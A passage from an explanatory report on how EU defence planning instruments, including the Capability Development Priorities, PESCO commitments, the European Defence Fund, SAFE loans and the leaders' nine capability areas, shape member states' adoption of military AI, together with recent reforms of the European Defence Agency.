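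There is no research group this time, so AI, autonomous systems and quantum technologies no longer have their own entries. The Agency chose the eight entries based on their maturity, their fit with existing joint work and the recommendations of the EU's separate annual report on defence readiness. A cruise missile programme is likely to do better on those criteria than research on how to certify a learning system, so the change does not necessarily mean that ministries have lost interest in these technologies.

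Whether AI appears to be part of a field depends heavily on how the field is described, as drone defence shows. In 2020, the Agency named AI as a possible subject for cooperation in drone defence. The field was selected again in 2026 and surely still needs software that can pick out a small drone on a crowded radar picture, but the Agency's public summary does not mention AI.

AI is absent from the titles, but the review's general findings are more worrying for AI. Member states increasingly agree on priorities, but they still buy most equipment nationally and often arrange cooperation only after making their own decisions. By then, each country may have chosen its own data formats and software supplier, and making the systems work together will probably cost more. The Agency recommends that member states consider cooperation at the start of national programmes.

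It also warns that ministries may neglect medium- and long-term needs, along with personnel, training and infrastructure, because they are focused on being ready by 2030. AI depends on several of these. An army can buy a recognition model in a year, but it also needs people to label its recordings, test the updates and notice when the model is wrong. The Agency also recommends bringing innovation into service faster, which could favour AI that companies already sell over research into making it reliable.

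### Whether the cloud and the ground vehicles count

The secure defence cloud and the unmanned ground vehicles are the two opportunities most plausibly called AI priorities. A simple test is whether each could achieve its stated purpose without AI.

André Denk, the Agency's chief executive, described the cloud as "a secure, federated cloud architecture for defence", Nordic Defence Sector reports. "Federated" usually means that countries keep their own servers and connect them under common rules. Such a network would be useful for maps, orders and maintenance records even if nobody ran an AI model on it.

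However, the cloud could supply the shared computing that the 2023 priorities leave out. To support AI development, it would need enough suitable processors to train models, and rules that let engineers in one country use recordings from another. It is best described as a computing priority that may benefit AI. The planned AI data space is closer to being an AI priority, because its purpose is to support AI, but it is not one of the eight opportunities.

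It is less clear whether the ground vehicles would use AI. "Modular" suggests a common chassis that can carry different equipment, such as a stretcher, a machine gun or a mine detector. "Interoperable" suggests that a Dutch unit could control an Estonian vehicle or repair it with its own parts. These vehicles could work by radio control or fixed rules, without AI, like a remotely steered casualty vehicle. A related PESCO project, Integrated Unmanned Ground Systems 2, also aims for an "unmanned asset" to support ground combat, according to the *2025 PESCO Projects Progress Report*.

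But radio control may fail when the vehicle is most needed. If an enemy jams the signal and the vehicle has to continue across ground full of shell holes and wreckage, fixed rules will probably not be enough to guide it. AI could therefore be optional for carrying supplies behind the lines but nearly essential for evacuating casualties under jamming.

The technical requirements could make this an AI priority, though the title alone does not. If ministries require the vehicles to keep moving without a radio link, they will in practice be asking for AI. An agreement on only a chassis and a radio standard would not require it, though a sensible modular design would leave room to add it later.

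## What obliges or persuades member states to follow the priorities

No EU rule obliges a member state to acquire AI for its armed forces. EU funding and pressure from other governments give ministries reasons to follow the agreed priorities, but ministries can follow them in many ways that don't involve AI. EU leaders gave AI its clearest political backing in March 2025, when they included it in the title of one of their priority areas.

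### Legal commitments

Under the EU treaties, defence is mainly the responsibility of national governments. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), governments generally have to agree unanimously on common defence policy, and the Commission's powers mostly concern the defence industry. A minister who approves the 22 priorities in the Steering Board therefore takes on no legal duty to buy anything.

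PESCO comes closest to creating such a duty. Every member state except Malta takes part, and the European Court of Auditors describes the commitments as legally binding. In the Council decision that founded PESCO in 2017, participating states promised, among other things, to:

- increase defence investment by joining projects "in accordance with CDP and Coordinated Annual Review (CARD)"
- help "overcome capability shortcomings identified under the Capability Development Plan (CDP) and CARD"
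- support CARD "to the maximum extent possible acknowledging the voluntary nature of the review"

The promise about CARD is weak because governments also called the review voluntary. The promise to overcome shortcomings is firmer, but each government can choose which ones to address. Portugal, for example, could join a project to buy tanker aircraft, do nothing about AI, and still help close a recognised gap.

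Under Article 46(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the other participants in Permanent Structured Cooperation can suspend a state that ignores its commitments, by a qualified majority vote in the Council. They would have little reason to do this over AI alone, because they would also lose a partner in other projects. Most of the pressure comes from reporting. Each state submits a national plan for meeting the commitments, and the High Representative reports to the Council on progress.

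PESCO projects are only modest evidence of interest in AI. The European Defence Agency supported ten of them in 2025, on subjects such as anti-torpedo defence, cargo aircraft and small remotely piloted aircraft. None has AI in its title, although several might use it.

### EU money

Funding gives the EU more influence, because ministries and companies must meet its conditions to receive the money. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund requires funded work to be consistent with the capability priorities that member states have agreed, particularly through the CDP. The Commission turns those priorities into annual calls for proposals, and national representatives vote on the programme. Groups of companies and research institutes from several countries then compete for the grants.

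The FaRADAI project shows how loose the connection can be. It works on frugal and robust AI for defence, and was among the winners of a call the Commission published in 2021 on "frugal learning" from small amounts of data. The call was consistent with the 2018 priorities, but these listed AI as an innovative technology without specifying a use, so a call on almost any other AI method would also have been consistent with them.

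A research grant is also weaker evidence of national demand than a prototype grant. The Fund can pay the full cost of research, but its basic rate for a prototype is at most 20%, plus ten percentage points for a PESCO project. Ministries usually have to pay most of the rest, so they have to want the product. A fully funded research project can go ahead even if no army plans to use the result.

The Agency's own research projects are better evidence of whether member states follow the priorities, because the participating ministries pay for them. In 2025, one of its technology groups completed the first phase of a project on swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Agency expected three more projects in that group, on autonomous systems and quantum navigation, to start in 2026, worth 21 million euros in total. Autonomous navigation was among the technologies on the 2018 list, so the connection between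 the priority and national spending is fairly clear in this case. Other Agency groups are using AI to help prototype a stealth drone, studying AI in missiles and munitions, and preparing a study of generative AI.

EU grants are small compared with national budgets. The European Court of Auditors counts 11.3 billion euros for EU defence programmes between 2021 and 2027, or about 1.6 billion a year. National defence budgets totalled 418 billion euros in 2025. A grant may enable a small ministry to afford a research project, but it will rarely change a large ministry's plans.

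Loans are available on a much larger scale. Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which the EU adopted in May 2025, offers up to 150 billion euros, and 19 member states had applied by January 2026, according to Clapp and Engel's *European defence readiness roadmap* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing. The loans can cover AI and electronic warfare, which form a single category. Suppliers in this category must be able to change the design of their products without restrictions from a country outside the scheme. That could rule out a targeting system built around an American AI model that the European supplier has no right to retrain.

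SAFE, the EU's largest source of defence finance, still leaves the choice to governments. They have to repay the money, and they can spend all of it on ammunition and air defence if those seem more urgent. Its spending categories also follow the priorities that EU leaders listed in 2025, not the CDP priorities that ministers approved in 2023.

### Context cases and roadmaps

After the 2018 revision, the Agency and national experts wrote a Strategic Context Case for each of the 11 priorities. Each one described the state of the field, the work under way and possible next steps. They were meant to help planners turn a heading such as "air superiority" into a project. AI belonged mainly under cross-domain capabilities, the priority that contained the innovative technologies.

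Priority Implementation Roadmaps now set out short-, medium- and long-term solutions for the 2023 priorities. Member states endorsed 16 roadmaps in 2024. In 2025, experts added one on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, according to the European Defence Agency.

The Agency's annual report does not list the subjects of the first 16 roadmaps. A roadmap devoted to AI is unlikely, because none of the 22 priorities has AI in its title, but AI could still be important in several roadmaps. The one on air transport, for instance, would be the natural place to decide who builds the software for sharing cargo space, which data each air force has to supply and when the system should be ready.

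A roadmap can influence a ministry mainly because the ministry's own experts helped to write it. If those experts have already agreed with colleagues in four other countries on what a cargo system should do, joining the project is easier for the ministry than starting again alone, though it can still decline to pay.

### The leaders' nine areas

On 6 March 2025, the European Council, which consists of the heads of state or government, named seven areas in which Europe needed stronger defences. The list later grew to include ground combat and maritime capabilities in connection with SAFE, as the *2025 PESCO Projects Progress Report* explains. The nine Priority Capability Areas are:

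- air and missile defence
- artillery systems, including deep strike
- missiles and ammunition
- drones and anti-drone systems
- strategic enablers
- military mobility
- cyber, artificial intelligence and electronic warfare
- ground combat
- maritime capabilities

The Commission and the High Representative published their White Paper on defence readiness later the same month. They called the relevant area "AI, Quantum, Cyber & Electronic Warfare", which includes military applications of AI and quantum computing. The leaders' wording leaves out quantum technology.

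This gives AI more prominence than it had in the 2023 list, but the area is broad. Electronic warfare includes jamming an enemy's radios and protecting one's own. A group of countries could make real progress in the area by buying jammers and secure networks, without spending anything on AI. The title also doesn't specify what armed forces should use AI for, whereas the 2023 list at least links it to particular tasks.

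The two lists differ in other ways too:

| | 22 Capability Development Priorities | Nine Priority Capability Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Defence ministers, with the Agency | EU leaders, with two later additions |
| Purpose | Guide planning across the full range of military capabilities | Close the most critical gaps and encourage joint projects |
| Deadline | No common deadline | 2030 |
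| Place of AI | In the descriptions of eight priorities | In the title of one area |

The leaders asked member states to work on these areas nationally and to form "capability coalitions", voluntary groups of countries that would plan joint projects under one or more lead nations. Clapp and Engel report that governments were expected to settle the coalitions' membership and governance by early 2026. They cite Luigi Scazzieri of the EU Institute for Security Studies, who questions whether the coalitions will attract enough countries without additional funding.

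Political direction of this kind can matter even though no court will enforce it. A defence minister who approves a capability priority may still have to persuade the finance ministry to fund it, and a prime minister who has publicly endorsed the area can settle that argument. The leaders' list could therefore have more influence than the CDP, but only in countries whose leaders care enough about an area to act on it.

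The wider plan for 2030 supports AI less than the title of the area suggests. In their October 2025 readiness roadmap, the Commission and the High Representative set targets that include 40% joint procurement by 2027 and delivery of SAFE-funded equipment by 2030. They also proposed four flagship projects, on drone defence, the eastern border, air defence and space, and planned to survey Europe's industrial capacity, starting with air and missile defence, drones and space systems. AI might contribute to any of these, but none is mainly about AI.

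According to Science Business' *The European Commission's new defence readiness roadmap*, defence AI is a major priority in the roadmap, and the Commission wants to make datasets for training AI easier to obtain. Legal permission to use data would help developers, but armed forces would still have to agree to share their recordings.

### Whether the lists compete

The two lists are compatible in principle. The Agency treats the 22 priorities as the baseline for long-term planning and the nine areas as a more urgent selection. Its project officer for the priorities, Conor Kirwan, wrote in the annual report that "all roads must lead to Rome: the EU Capability Development Priorities". A country that buys better air defences, for example, can address both lists at once.

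The nine areas compete with the Capability Development Plan's priorities for staff and money. André Denk said the Agency had arranged its working groups with member states to support the nine areas, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*. Experts working on a joint drone purchase for 2028, for example, have less time to work on a capability for 2040.

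The nine areas help companies with AI products that are nearly ready, because ministries have a political reason to buy them before 2030. Work on data, testing and certification could lose out, because it may take longer and give leaders nothing to show voters by then. This work would fit better under a long-term capability plan, but the 2023 priorities don't cover it properly either.

### The first readiness report

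The roadmap originally called for the Commission and the High Representative to report to the European Council every October on progress towards 2030. EU leaders later asked the European Defence Agency to prepare the report, with support from both. This change fits an argument by Nick Witney of the European Council on Foreign Relations, noted by Clapp and Engel, that the roadmap shifts power towards the Commission and that several governments responded by trying to strengthen the Agency.

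The European Defence Agency announced on 30 September 2026 that ministers had welcomed the first Annual Defence Readiness Report. Plevák's *Evropská obranná agentura* (2026) reports that the EU was not arming quickly or efficiently enough to meet its 2030 goal. ntv's *Analyse offenbart Lücken in Verteidigungsfähigkeit der EU* (2026) describes serious weaknesses in the air, in drones and in ammunition stocks, and an apparent lack of commitment to fixing them.

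The EU has not released the full text of the report, according to *欧盟交出首份防务“体检报告”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site People's Daily Online (人民网). Outsiders therefore can't check what progress the Agency found in the area that contains AI. Ministers can still press each other in private, but without the text a parliament or newspaper cannot easily ask why its own country has fallen behind on military AI.

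### National reasons for adopting AI

Armed forces were using AI before it appeared in the 2018 priorities. Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that European militaries had used it for about ten years in personnel management, logistics and maintenance. She said it became a priority around 2015, when the technology had matured enough to be useful. The CDP may have encouraged later projects, but it can't be the reason armed forces started using AI.

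Germany and France show how governments can act without an EU priority. Germany has reached an agreement with Ukraine that Euronews describes as one of many European deals to bring AI into weapons and military decision-making. The partnership gives Germany access to wartime experience that an EU planning document cannot supply. In 2024, France set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI. In both cases, the national government could choose its own partners, budget and timetable.

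These examples show that national needs and direct partnerships are sufficient reasons to invest, though the CDP may still have influenced German or French planners. Both governments have also resisted a larger EU role in choosing projects. Clapp and Engel report that before the December 2025 summit, Germany, France and Italy opposed endorsing the Commission's flagships at EU level, arguing that large capability projects should remain national or go through NATO.

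NATO has more influence than the CDP on most defence ministries. Of the 27 member states, 23 belong to the alliance, and the Agency's 2020 review found that NATO's targets were their main multilateral guide. NATO planners work out what the alliance needs, divide it among the allies and give each defence ministry its own targets. The CDP sets no such national targets. A Dutch planner can read in the 2023 list that Europe needs AI for air transport, but not how much of the work the Netherlands should do.

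### The auditors' criticism and the stronger Agency

EU capability planning mostly works from the bottom up, with each country identifying its own needs. The European Court of Auditors considers the lack of an effective top-down process a weakness. In its 2026 review, it warned that this could lead to duplication, fragmented investment and persistent gaps. It had already pointed to the problem in 2019.

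They also found that governments struggle to measure their own cooperation. In 2007, ministers agreed that 35% of equipment spending should go to joint projects, but never turned this into binding national targets. The share was about 18% in 2021. Since 2022, the Agency has not reported it consistently because member states have supplied incomplete data. Without complete data, it is hard to press a ministry to cooperate more.

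The reply to the auditors is that governments designed the system this way. They command the forces, pay for them and answer to voters if soldiers die because they had the wrong equipment. Some member states are outside NATO and have their own views on what their armies are for. The treaties do not give any EU body the authority to assign capabilities to member states.

This is a good argument for letting national governments decide matters such as how many tanks they need. It is less convincing for the data, computing and testing that military AI programmes could share, because no single ministry has much reason to propose them. Governments could ask the Agency to identify these shared needs and invite particular countries to lead the work. Each country could still refuse, but it would have to answer a specific request. NATO's targets work partly in this way, without giving the alliance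 control over national budgets.

The EU has started to move in this direction. The EU Military Staff is preparing a classified overview of capability shortfalls that covers more than the needs of EU missions. It will update the overview every year and feed it into CARD. The new process was not yet formal when the auditors completed their review.

Ministers also decided in May 2026 to strengthen the Agency in three steps over three years. The European Defence Agency says that the first step concentrates on two areas:

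- **Innovation:** more campaigns in which armed forces try out new technology under realistic conditions.
- **Procurement:** a centre with contract and armament experts that can run several joint purchases at once, mainly of services and equipment already on the market.

Agence Europe reports that the Agency had 235 staff in December 2025 and planned to add 50 by the end of 2026. Later steps in 2027 and 2028 are due to cover its other functions, including a more central role in capability development.

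Experiments may do more for the adoption of AI than another list of priorities would, because a ministry that has seen a system work or fail can better judge whether to buy it. In 2025, 108 experts from 22 countries took part in a European Defence Agency campaign on autonomous logistics and produced a guide that ministries can use when buying such systems. The Agency also tested AI that supports decisions in air and missile defence.

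The procurement centre could then make it easier for ministries to act on what they learn. If five armies want the same maintenance software, the Agency could negotiate one contract and ask for common data formats. The reform does not allow the Agency to force a sixth army to join, and Denk says that "Member States remain firmly in the driving seat".
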